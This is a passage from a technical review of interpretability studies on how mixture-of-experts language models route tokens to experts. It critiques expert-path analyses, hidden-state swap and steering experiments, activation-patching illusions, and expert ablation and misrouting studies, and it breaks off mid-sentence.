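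Herbst and colleagues' argument against broad domains has a similar weakness. They grouped the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's tokens departed from the layer's average. In late layers, the tokens that experts promoted departed most at the finest level, which they take as strong support for narrow tasks. But dividing categories more finely can never lower this measure. An expert devoted to biology would also score higher at the fine level if it favoured some biological words over others.

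### Expert paths

Ye and colleagues agree that individual experts respond to unrelated things, but their remedy is to look at a token's expert path over several layers, counting only the top-ranked expert at each. A path can be specific even if none of its experts are. For example, if an expert in one layer takes words for injuries and electronic components, and an expert in the next takes words for injuries and commas, only words for injuries go to both.

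In their best-known example, they traced the token ":" through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They had language models write texts in which the colon marks a type in program code, introduces a list, or separates hours from minutes. In a diagram of 500 paths, the three uses form different bundles. The token's identity can't explain the difference, since the token is always the same.

The surrounding text, however, can explain why the paths differ. The colon in "09:30" follows a digit, and a type annotation appears in code, so the paths may separate digits from letters or code from prose without reflecting the colon's function. One of the paper's own samples would allow a fairer comparison. The line `def multiply_values(a: int, b: int) -> int: return a * b` contains two colons that mark types and one that opens the function body. If the type colons consistently took different paths from the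 last colon, the difference between code and prose could not be the reason. It would also help to report how accurately the path identifies a colon's use in new text, and whether the expert at one well-chosen layer identifies it just as well.

In a broader test, Ye and colleagues recorded paths for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens over layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. One path grouped "overseas" with two Chinese words of similar meaning, and another grouped "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish "grasa" (fat) and the Chinese term for blood lipids. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion paths. If selections were random, almost no two of the 10 million tokens would share a path, so the groups reflect structure in the hidden states. But groups this specific tend to be coherent however one forms them. To show that paths are the natural unit, one would have to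 compare the groups they form with equally small groups of tokens chosen only for having similar hidden states.

Ye and colleagues made part of that comparison. At each layer they sorted tokens into 32 clusters, using the router-visible part, the router-blind part or the whole hidden state, and then grouped tokens that stayed together from layer 8 to layer 16. They sampled 100 groups of each type and had an automated scorer remove the roughly 5% that made no sense. Among ten tokens from a group, the average number of distinct tokens was:

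| Clusters based on | Distinct tokens out of ten |
|---|---|
| Router-visible part | 4.3 |
| Router-blind part | 1.1 |
| Whole hidden state | 1.4 |

All three types of group were equally easy to interpret, so coherence is not unique to the router-visible part. However, blind-part groups mostly repeat a single token, while visible-part groups contain different tokens with a similar role. Ye and colleagues conclude that the visible part encodes "semantic function" and the blind part preserves the wording.

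As with the probes, the two parts differ greatly in size. A projection onto 32 random directions would also lose much of the information that distinguishes one token from another, and that loss alone might produce more varied groups. Clustering on random projections of the same size would show how much the router's particular directions add. The comparison should also use groups of similar size, since ten tokens from a larger group are likely to be more varied.

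A path also records selections without explaining them. If a path includes layer 12, it is circular to say that a colon went to expert 17 at layer 12 because it followed that path. The earlier selections on the path may only reflect what the hidden state already contained. Because Ye and colleagues track only the top-ranked expert, their paths leave out three of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b selects at each layer.

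### Selection and computation

The findings of Lasy and colleagues and Ye and colleagues are compatible, because narrow paths can run through experts that each serve many topics. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that paths may be easier to interpret. The two groups disagree about which description of selection is more useful. Features are better for predicting one expert at one layer because they exist before the router chooses.

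*The Expert Strikes Back* differs from RouterInterp on whether the tokens sent to an expert belong to one narrow task (selection) and on whether the expert performs one operation on them (computation). A test on all selected tokens could settle the question about selection. Herbst and colleagues found that a single neuron inside an expert often identifies a concept almost perfectly, which bears on computation. That result is partly due to their search, which picks the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE but has only one network per layer to choose from in a dense model.

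Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) also study computation in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, and found that small experimental networks with sparser routing represent features more cleanly. Lasy and colleagues reply that this result concerns the experts' weights, and that a router could still send unrelated features to an expert that represents each of them cleanly. In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) draw the same distinction outside language models, pointing out that knowing which image categories go to an expert doesn't reveal what the expert encodes.

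Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, show that expert selection carries information about the computation. At one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, they trained a separate small SAE on each expert's output. Together these SAEs explained 51.8% of the variance, compared with 38.7% when they shuffled the SAEs among the experts. Some of this advantage comes from the architecture, because each expert can write in at most 704 of the model's 2,816 dimensions. The result does not show why the router selected the expert.

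Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens that have similar features or tokens that need similar processing. Expert 2 in gpt-oss-20b would be a good test case. If it outputs much the same vector for "bruised" as for "diode", it may perform one operation on unrelated inputs, as we would expect if routers group tokens by the processing they need. If it outputs different vectors, several operations probably share its parameters. In either case, the tokens' shared need for processing could explain how the router's weights developed, but it would not by itself explain what triggers the selection.

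## Editing the hidden state to test what changes the selection

Neither Lasy and colleagues' feature rankings nor the routing probes show whether changing the hidden state would change the selection. Editing the hidden state can settle this, because the experimenter decides what changes and holds the rest fixed. At the edited layer, the router's weights already determine much of the result, so it is hard to choose edits whose outcome isn't known in advance. It is also hard to distinguish an edit's effect from that of any other disturbance of the same size.

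### Swapping parts between two tokens

Take two tokens, A and B, that select different experts at some layer. Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be their hidden states after normalisation, and let $P$ be the projection onto the directions the router reads. A hybrid state combines A's router-visible part with B's router-blind part:

$$x_{AB} = P x_A + (I - P) x_B$$

The blind part adds nothing to the scores, so $W x_{AB} = W x_A$. The router therefore selects the same experts with the same gate weights for the hybrid as for A, whatever B's blind part contains. This follows from the algebra, so a different result when running the model would point to a bug in the code.

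The effect on later layers has to be measured. The experimenter replaces A's state with the hybrid, reruns the rest of the model and records which experts the later routers select. For example, suppose this layer's router has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the next layer's router has the rows (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), there is no normalisation, and the layers in between write nothing.

| Visible part from | Blind part from | State | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
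|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | (2, 1, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | (2, 1, −5) | 1 | 2 |
| B | A | (1, 2, 5) | 2 | 1 |
| B | B | (1, 2, −5) | 2 | 2 |

Here the blind part determines the next selection. But if expert 1 wrote (0, 0, −10) and expert 2 wrote (0, 0, 10), the fifth column would be 2, 2, 1, 1. The visible part would then determine the next selection through the experts it had selected. The algebra fixes the fourth column in both cases, but not the fifth.

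Ye and colleagues suggest such edits. They expect that changing the visible part could steer selection "without corrupting content", and that changing the blind part could alter what the experts process without changing the routing. Their evidence comes from probes and clusters, and they leave open whether the separation survives in the model's later behaviour.

A variant of the swap would test the claim that experts turn blind content into the next router's signal. The experimenter would give B's blind part only to the selected experts, leaving the residual stream and the router's input unchanged. The selection at this layer would stay the same, and later selections could change only because the experts' outputs had changed. The complementary test would swap the blind part in the residual stream but keep the experts' original outputs, which would measure how much routing information the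 residual stream carries to later layers on its own.

Two random tokens differ in word, position and subject, so a swap between them shows that the blind part affects later selections but not which of these differences is responsible. Pairs with the same token in different contexts, such as the colons that Ye and colleagues traced, would narrow down the possibilities. The other tokens keep their original states, and later attention layers may copy A's information back from them, so a weak effect on later selections doesn't prove that the blind part was unimportant.

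Comparing models also requires a measure of changed experts that doesn't depend on how many experts each model selects. *Launch-Bound and Substitutable* (2026), a study of methods for speeding up mixture-of-experts models, notes that replacing one expert lowers Jaccard similarity by $2/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of experts selected per token. The drop is 0.222 for a model that selects eight experts and 0.286 for one that selects six, so the same change looks larger in the second model. Counting replaced experts per token avoids this problem, and it reversed the order of two models in that study.

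### Fading out one of the router's inputs

Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, edited a router's input directly, though in a model they had designed for the purpose. Each router receives the usual hidden state $x$ and a 128-number vector $r$ that the experts never receive. The model updates $r$ after every mixture-of-experts layer. They built these models from two small dense models, SmolLM2-135M and Gemma-270M. Each layer has 16 routed experts, and the router selects two for each token. They trained each version three times.

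To measure how much the routers depended on $r$, they multiplied its contribution by a factor $\lambda$ and lowered the factor from 1 to 0 in steps:

$$\text{scores}(\lambda) = W_x x + \lambda W_r r$$

They held $x$ and $r$ fixed and did not pass the new selection on to later layers, so the results show only the direct effect. Removing the contribution entirely changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in the SmolLM2-based models and 69.9% in the Gemma-based ones.

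These effects are large. Sixteen experts allow 120 pairs, so a new pair drawn at random would differ from the old one 99.2% of the time. But $r$ is only known to be zero at the start. Each of its entries can grow to 5 or −5 as updates accumulate, so later routers may never receive a vector near zero in normal use. Part of $W_r r$ may also be nearly the same for every token. As with the zero ablations discussed earlier, replacing $r$ with its average at that layer, or with its value for another token, would separate this constant part from information about the token.

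In a second experiment, Javat and Kazakov cancelled single updates to $r$ and reran everything after them. They examined 96 selection decisions per model family and measured the change in the selection margin. For each decision, they compared these total effects with rankings computed from the unedited run. The rank correlations for one training run were:

| Basis of the ranking | SmolLM2-based | Gemma-based |
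|---|---|---|
| Length of the update | 0.187 | 0.341 |
| Exact direct contribution to the margin | 0.369 | 0.823 |
| Gradient of the margin times the update | 0.769 | 0.890 |

The direct contribution is exact, but it predicts the total effect less well than the gradient, which also covers influence that passes through later layers. Javat and Kazakov found the same pattern in ordinary mixture-of-experts models they trained for comparison. Li, Zhang and colleagues' method of dividing up router scores reached average correlations of 0.570 and 0.620 in those models, while a gradient method reached 0.721 and 0.782. These outside results support using router sub-scores as a rough guide, at least in small models.

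Cancelling the single update with the largest direct contribution moved the margin by an average of 0.276 in the SmolLM2-based models and 0.426 in the Gemma-based ones. It also changed some later selections and slightly altered the model's output. The first experiment removed the whole history of updates at once, so the contrast between the two results is unsurprising.

### Steering toward an expert's centroid

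Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, pushed the router's input toward a chosen expert. They worked with purpose-built models of 76 to 84 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text, with 1,024 very small experts in each of eight layers. The router compresses the hidden state to a position $p$ with 64 coordinates and length one. It scores each expert by the cosine similarity between $p$ and a learned point for that expert, the centroid. The edit adds a multiple of the target's centroid $c$ and restores the length:

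$$p' = \frac{p + \lambda c}{\lVert p + \lambda c \rVert}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and an expert associated with time words like "before" and "after", the total probability that the next word would be a time word rose by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. It rose for 98% of the prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for". For an expert associated with places, the median increase over 39 prompts was 56%.

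The effect on selection follows almost entirely from the formula. If $c$ also has length one and its similarity to $p$ was $q$, the new similarity is $\sqrt{(1+q)/2}$. For an expert whose centroid was at right angles to the token's position, similarity rises from 0 to 0.71. Unrelated directions in 64 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.12 above or below zero, so the target expert will usually rank at or near the top. Ternovtsii and Bilak measured word probabilities, not selections. Their experiment therefore shows what happens when the router selects an expert, but not which property of a natural token leads the router to select it.

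The edit also affects experts other than its target, because adding a centroid changes the position's similarity to every other centroid in the layer. When Ternovtsii and Bilak steered toward the time expert alone, the probability of time words rose by 567% in one test. When they also added the centroid of a place expert in the same layer, the increase fell to 41%. When they instead combined the time expert with a number expert in a different layer, the increase was 513%. A matching control would steer toward random centroids by the same amount.

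They did include a random control when they blocked experts instead. Blocking the time expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7%, while blocking one random expert had no effect. That control is weak because the model uses only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts for any token, so a random one is almost never among them. Blocking another expert that the model had selected for the token would have been a fairer comparison.

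Similar steering worked in a version with an ordinary linear router, where the edit added a constant to one expert's score. The probability of place words rose by 293% with the linear router, and the probability of time words rose by 107% with the cosine router in the same set of tests. These figures can't be used to rank the two designs because the word categories differ. But steering worked with both routers, so it doesn't depend on the cosine router's special geometry. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't claim that their results extend to models with billions of parameters.

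### States the model never produces

A hybrid of A and B may be a state that no text would produce. If one part comes from program code and the other from a recipe, later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training, and their response may be poor evidence about normal use. Copying B's whole state is a useful reference because the model did produce that state, though in another context. The experimenter can also measure the distance from each hybrid to the nearest real state, compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring real states, and check whether the results hold for the hybrids closest to real states.

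A hybrid can also have the wrong length. If the experimenter edits $h$, the state before normalisation, a long blind part can change the selection in a model with biases, as in the earlier example where (2, 1, 5) went to expert 1 and (2, 1, 50) to expert 2. A swap that took the 50 from another token would seem to show that blind content affects selection, although only the length was responsible. Rescaling B's blind part prevents this:

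$$h_{AB} = P h_A + \frac{\lVert (I-P)h_A \rVert}{\lVert (I-P)h_B \rVert}\,(I-P)h_B$$

Here $P$ must come from the router matrix multiplied by the learned scale $\gamma$. The hybrid then has exactly the same length and scores as A. Running the swap with and without rescaling would show how much the length of the blind part matters in a real model.

The test also has to control for the size of the edit, because any sufficiently large change to the visible part will alter the selection. An edit that removes language information, for example, has to change the selection more than a random edit of equal length. The random direction has to come from the visible part. In OLMoE, a random vector in the full hidden state has only about 3% of its squared length in the 64 visible dimensions, so it would be far too weak a control, and almost any targeted edit would seem unusually effective by comparison.

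*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) tested random noise on its own and concluded that standard routing is "brittle", because small meaningless changes alter the selected experts. *Variational Routing* (2026) describes a layer-by-layer test of this kind on Granite-MoE-3B, in which selections were especially unstable in layers 5 to 8, 19 to 20 and 28 to 31. A study that edits only one layer could therefore find a strong effect just because that layer's selections change easily.

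### Near-ties and numerical noise

Some selections change without any edit, because rounding alone can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* measured how often this happens by running Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 maths problems in one software system, then passing the same text through another system with the same weights. About 10% of router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. If the differences had been independent across the model's 48 layers, more than 99% of tokens would have had at least one, so the differences are somewhat concentrated in particular tokens.

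Larger disturbances change many more selections. Two studies reduced the precision of a model's weights but left the router's weights unchanged, so the selections could change only because the hidden states had changed.

| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| Same weights, two software systems | About 10% of router decisions |
| Weights compressed with a method called AWQ | 31.0% of top-ranked experts, 86.8% of selected sets |
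| Weights compressed to 4 bits by several methods | 40% to 57% of selected sets |

The second row comes from *Inference for Reasoning Models* and the third from *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which tested OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gap within the second row would be expected if margins are narrow at the cut-off. For the same edit, a study that counts any change in the set will report much larger effects than one that counts only changes of the top expert. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* notes that some margins are as small as the spacing between neighbouring numbers in the router's 16-bit format. Some of these selections may be exact ties, which the model breaks by a fixed rule regardless of the token.

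Two runs can route differently for reasons other than numerical noise. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of changed routing in reinforcement learning: differences between software systems, weight updates made while the model is still learning from older responses, and responses from an earlier version of the model. Only the first occurs with identical weights, so a noise estimate for an editing experiment should include just that source.

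If 10% of later selections change after the swap, the blind part may still have had no particular influence. The swap changes the inputs of every later calculation, and that alone may flip near-ties. Running all versions on the same system with a fixed order of operations makes the comparison repeatable, but it doesn't remove the near-ties. A placebo edit would estimate their contribution. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) describes a suitable one. It keeps the selected experts, their gate weights and their outputs the same, and changes only the order in which the computer adds the outputs. In exact arithmetic this would change nothing, so any later change of expert must come from rounding.

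Experimenters should also report results by selection margin, because the bound from Labzin and colleagues rules out changes from small disturbances when the margin is wide. Suppose a targeted edit changes 14% of selections and a random edit of equal length changes 12%. If the targeted edit changes 6% of the selections with wide margins and the random edit changes none of them, the targeted direction clearly matters despite the small overall difference. A large overall effect can also consist almost entirely of changes to near-ties.

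The number of near-ties varies between routers. *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares routers that blend all experts with routers that pick one, and proves that their performance gap depends on how much of the input lies near ties. Under its assumptions, the share of inputs with a margin below $t$ is at most proportional to $t$. If a real router behaved this way at the cut-off, halving the size of an edit would roughly halve the number of selections it changes, and there would be no threshold below which edits never change a selection.

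### What gradients miss

Using gradients takes less compute than running each edit, but gradients describe only arbitrarily small changes. According to *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the gate weights vary smoothly with the scores while the selected set stays the same, but may jump when the set changes.

In the first section's example, experts 1, 2 and 3 score 1.6, 1.8 and 1.2, and the router selects the top two. The gradient of expert 3's gate weight is zero because a tiny increase in its score leaves it unselected. Raising the score by 0.39 still has no effect, but raising it by 0.41 makes expert 3 replace expert 1 with a gate weight of 0.45, a change that no gradient at the original scores could predict.

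The gradient of the margin doesn't have this problem, since a router score is a smooth function of the hidden state. This may explain why gradients did so well in Javat and Kazakov's comparison, where the outcome was the change in the margin. For an edit to the router's own input, the exact result is available anyway. For edits further back, gradients can pick out candidate edits, and full reruns can then test them. The gradient of the margin can still fail for these earlier edits if a router between the edit and the router being studied switches experts.

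### Can patching a direction mislead?

The edits so far replace a whole part of the state or push it in a known direction. Researchers often search instead for a single direction that represents a concept. They patch the state by copying its value along a direction from one run into another, and they keep the direction whose patch changes the output most. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a patch can change the output even if the model doesn't use the direction.

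The trick requires two directions. The disconnected direction has different values for the two inputs but does not affect the output. The dormant direction could affect the output but has the same value for both inputs. Patching along their sum transfers the difference from the disconnected direction into the dormant one.

Their toy network turns an input $t$ into the hidden state $(t, 0, t)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals $t$. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant, meaning it is always zero in a normal run. The value therefore reaches the output through the third coordinate. For inputs of 1 and 5 the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second state into the first along (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output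 for an input of 5, which makes the patched direction look as though it carries the input, even though it doesn't include the third coordinate.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an older model without routed experts. The task was the earlier Mary and John example, where the model has to supply the name that occurs only once. They found a direction for the order of the names with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has a desired effect. The figures show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means that no preference remained on average.

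| What they patched | Inside the feed-forward network of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Inside the feed-forward network, most of the effect vanished once Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the network's output matrix ignores. Patching the whole state there slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, and they accept the direction there as faithful to the model's computation.

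Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that real hidden states vary with the input even in directions that the next component ignores, so a good representation will often have a disconnected part. They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The direction in the feed-forward network changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. On the percentage scale, a fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so one that consistently shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

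Wu and colleagues' most pointed objection is that the test also rejects the toy network's third coordinate, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears. But this happens only if the vector is left at its reduced length. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, which gives an output of 5, so the third coordinate passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. The test can't separate the two directions in this network whether or not the vector is rescaled to length one, which supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the test, though not quite for the reason they give.

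The dispute is partly about what a patch is supposed to establish. Whether the edit uses a normally idle pathway doesn't matter for controlling a model, but it matters a great deal for explaining why the model did what it did on an ordinary text, and Makelov and colleagues' warning holds for that purpose.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a simpler check: comparing every learned patch with a patch of the whole state. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. By this rule, the rest of the feed-forward state in GPT-2 would contribute roughly −55%. Even the accepted direction in the residual stream has an effect 17 points larger than that of the whole state. They trace most such excesses to the training objective, so a stronger patch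 is not by itself better evidence. In fourteen models, DAS patches just before the output far exceeded the whole-state effect when the objective rewarded ever larger changes, but came close to that effect when it was set as the target.

### When the problem affects router-blind directions

For a router, the blind part of the hidden state is disconnected by definition, at least after normalisation and at the same layer. The swap avoids the problem there because it replaces the visible and blind parts separately. Router scores are linear in $x$, so the effects of the two replacements add up exactly. Replacing the blind part has no effect, so replacing the visible part has the same effect as replacing the whole state.

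The problem returns if someone patches a direction with components in both parts. Take the router with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) again, and two tokens with the states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5). The router sends both to expert 1. Patching from the second token into the first along (1, 0, 1), scaled to length one, adds (−5, 0, −5) and gives (−3, 1, 0), so the router now selects expert 2. An experimenter might conclude that the difference between the tokens drives the choice of expert, but the tokens differ only in the third coordinate, which this router ignores.

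Directions found by DAS or a probe, differences between the average states of two classes, and SAE features can all have components in both parts. Two checks would reveal the error in the example. Patching along only the visible component, (1, 0, 0), changes nothing, because both tokens have the value 2 there. After patching the whole state, the router still selects expert 1 for the token. Finding a direction that changes the selection is no evidence on its own, since every router responds to some directions. The two tokens must also differ along the visible component in normal runs, by enough to overcome the margin.

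A blind direction can still affect later layers, because other components can use it. Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 and found no direction that all later components ignore. So if swapping the blind part changes later selections, that is not the kind of illusion they describe. The two halves of a hybrid may still be mismatched, which four runs would reveal, with neither half swapped, each swapped alone, and both swapped. If swapping each half alone changes far more later selections than swapping both, much of the effect comes from the mismatch and not from what either half contains.

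## Removing or replacing the selected experts

Researchers can let the router choose and then switch off an expert it selected or run a different one instead. These experiments measure how a selection affects the model's output, but they can't show why the router made it. Suppose a model predicts the token after a colon less well without expert 17. The expert was evidently useful there, but its score at that layer depends only on the hidden state, the router matrix and any bias, so the router would have selected it even if the expert's weights had been replaced with random ones.

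### Do routing statistics identify important experts?

Engineers often shrink a model by removing experts that rank low on some routing statistic, such as how often the router selects them. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such statistics predict the damage from removing an expert at a particular token. In Pearl's terms, they tested whether an association predicts the result of an intervention. For each expert in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they computed four statistics: selection frequency, mean activation size, activation spread, and mean gate weight when selected.

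At each of 200 token positions in Wikipedia text, they ranked the selected experts by one statistic, set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero, and measured the change in the loss on the next token. Then they restored that expert and did the same with the lowest-ranked one. The other selected experts kept their gate weights, and shared experts stayed on. If a statistic identifies important experts, the first removal should raise the loss more than the second. Cohen's $d$ expresses the difference relative to its variation between positions:

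$$d = \frac{\text{mean}(\Delta L_{\text{high}} - \Delta L_{\text{low}})}{\text{standard deviation}(\Delta L_{\text{high}} - \Delta L_{\text{low}})}$$

Three models, five layers per model and four statistics gave 60 tests. All effects were below $d = 0.23$, and no test met the corrected criterion, which required a t-test result of $p < 0.0025$ and agreement from a Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to outliers. To check that the method could detect an effect, Engmann and colleagues also ranked the experts by their gate weight at the token they were testing. This ranking predicted importance only at OLMoE's last layer, with $d = 0.231$ and $p = 0.0013$.

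The two results differ less than they seem to. The largest of the 60 effects, for the spread of activations at Qwen's last layer, was $d = 0.222$ with a t-test $p$ of 0.002. Engmann and colleagues classify it as noise because the Wilcoxon test gave $p = 0.036$. But the Wilcoxon test for the gate weight at OLMoE's last layer gave $p = 0.019$, which is also above the corrected threshold, 0.01 for that experiment. Both results therefore fail if the Wilcoxon test must meet the corrected threshold as well as the t-test, and pass if 0.05 is enough for the Wilcoxon test.

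Their published values also suggest that some of the statistics have a weak effect. Averaged over the 15 tests of each ranking, they come to:

| Experts ranked by | Tests with positive $d$ | Average $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| How often the router selects them | 10 of 15 | 0.03 |
| Mean gate weight when selected | 8 of 15 | 0.01 |
| Spread of activations | 12 of 15 | 0.06 |
| Average size of activations | 14 of 15 | 0.06 |
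| Gate weight at the tested token | 13 of 15 | 0.08 |

Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent across layers, as expected if there were no effect. But for the average size of activations, 14 of the 15 signs are positive, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 tries if the tests were independent. An effect of 0.06 is still too small to identify the important expert at a given token. Engmann and colleagues' confidence intervals extend about 0.14 to either side, so they claim only that no statistic has a reliably positive effect.

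The study also limits the scope of its claims. It removed one expert at one position, whereas engineers remove an expert for all tokens and then usually retrain the model. The three models tested select between 6.7% and 12.5% of their routed experts, and the result may not hold for models like Mixtral that select a larger share.

The result is also of little use for judging pruning because the total damage from removing an expert is roughly its damage per use multiplied by how often the model uses it. If two experts each reduce the loss by 0.01 when selected, and the router selects one for 20% of tokens and the other for 2%, removing the first does ten times as much total damage. Usage would then be a good guide to which experts to prune, even though it didn't predict how much removing an expert matters at a single token.

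### How much each selected expert adds

Engmann and colleagues have another explanation for why pruning works. At 500 positions in OLMoE, they removed selected experts one after another at a single layer, starting with the highest gate weight. The average increase in loss, in nats, was:

| Experts removed, of eight | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
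| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

An increase in loss of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 8%, and an increase of 0.431 lowers it by about 35%. Even at the last layer, the median increase was below 0.02. A minority of positions raise the average, and the loss at the worst 5% rose by more than 2.6 nats. Engmann and colleagues conclude that removing almost any experts is harmless in the early and middle layers they tested, so almost any rule for choosing which to remove would look harmless there.

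They call this redundancy, which suggests that the eight experts can substitute for one another. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that the layer's whole routed output at one token matters little for the next prediction. Removing the eighth expert as well would help distinguish the two. If that did no damage either, the prediction would not need any of the eight experts at that position, so substitution among them would not explain the result. Small losses can also add up when an engineer prunes every layer for every token.

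Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, added experts one at a time instead of removing them. They froze the router's selection, started with only the top-scoring expert, then added the others in order of router score and measured how much each lowered the loss. In OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE-16B, 24 of 39 additions helped and the other 15 were inconclusive. At OLMoE's last layer, the second expert lowered the loss by 0.091 nats and the eighth by 0.003. At its fourth layer, the second expert lowered the loss by only 0.009 nats. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, 11 of 15 additions were inconclusive, perhaps because its two shared experts already provide much of the reduction in loss.

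These additions matter because the selected experts overlap in the inputs they handle. For each expert, Tian and colleagues found the 128 directions that best describe the hidden states the router sends to it. They then measured how much of a token's hidden state a further expert's directions cover beyond what the earlier experts' directions cover. In all 39 comparisons, the selected expert covered more than the highest-scoring unselected one. But this advantage was smaller when the earlier experts were the ones actually selected with it than when they were substitutes. The router therefore doesn't seem to assign each expert a separate piece of the hidden state, yet later experts can still improve the prediction. Overlapping inputs are weak evidence that an expert is dispensable, since two experts can compute different things from the same directions.

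Adding an expert also brings the layer's output closer to what later layers received in training, which alone could lower the loss. The expert's average output might lower it almost as much as its actual output for the token. Adding the average instead would show how much of the gain depends on what the expert computes for that token.

Tian and colleagues also replaced selected experts with others. In seven of nine model-layer combinations, replacing the top-scoring expert did more damage than replacing all the other selected experts together. The exceptions were OLMoE's eighth layer and its last layer, where replacing the other seven together did more damage.

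### Would a different set have been better?

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* compares sets of experts that all contain the model's usual number. Yoon and colleagues had four models solve hard maths problems and kept the solutions with correct answers. At a given layer, they drew 32 alternative sets for each token. To draw each set, they added random noise to the scores of the 32 highest-scoring experts and selected the top k again. They then recomputed the gate weights, ran the rest of the model, and recorded the probability of the token that came next in the solution. The model's weights and the text stayed fixed.

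For most tokens, every set gave the next token a probability close to 100%. Yoon and colleagues call a token "fragile" if the alternatives gave the next token an average probability of at most 50%. At each model's last layer, the results for fragile tokens were:

| Model | Share of tokens | Probability with the router's set | Probability with the best set | Router's set was the best of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
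| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| OLMoE | 14.8% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 6.4% |

The experiment shows that the frozen model contains better sets of experts than the router chose. It is weaker evidence that the router chose badly, because Yoon and colleagues used the next token to identify the best set, and the router can't see that token. Suppose two words are equally plausible, and some sets favour one while the rest favour the other. The best set in hindsight always favours the word that came next, so even an ideal router would fall short of it.

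By chance, the router's set would be the best of 33 about 3% of the time, and in three models it was the best less often than that. The alternatives are noisy variants of the router's set, so that set should tend to rank near the middle, and its low rate of being best doesn't mean that the router did worse than chance. In Qwen3, it was among the top ten for 36.7% of fragile tokens, compared with 30% by chance. The probability under the router's set closely tracked the average over the alternatives, which is more informative than its rank and suggests that the exact choice among high-scoring experts matters little on average. The alternatives all came from the 32 highest-scoring experts, so this comparison doesn't show how the router's set would compare with low-scoring ones.

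Yoon and colleagues attribute this to training, which measures the loss only for the set of experts that ran and so gives the router no information about whether another set would have done better. To test whether the router could learn to choose better sets, they trained only the last layer's router matrix, less than 0.001% of the parameters, in Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. For tokens with a high loss, they sampled alternative sets and adjusted the router towards the best one if it did better than the current set. The models routed normally at test time. On problems from the AIME and HMMT maths competitions, the chance of at least one correct answer in K attempts rose slightly for most values of K.

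Since nothing else changed, the new router must have caused the improvement. But Yoon and colleagues didn't compare it with a router trained on the same maths solutions with the ordinary loss, so it isn't clear that comparing sets helped. The effect per token was also tiny. Their figures imply that the probability of the next token, averaged over all tokens of the same competition solutions, rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%.

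### Steering towards experts that help in English

Bandarkar and colleagues changed the selection to improve performance in other languages. Besides the similar routing of different languages in the middle layers, described earlier, they had found that models did better in languages whose middle-layer routing resembled that of English. To test whether this relationship was causal, they identified experts that the router selects much more often for English maths or medical text than for general English text. They then raised those experts' scores in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages:

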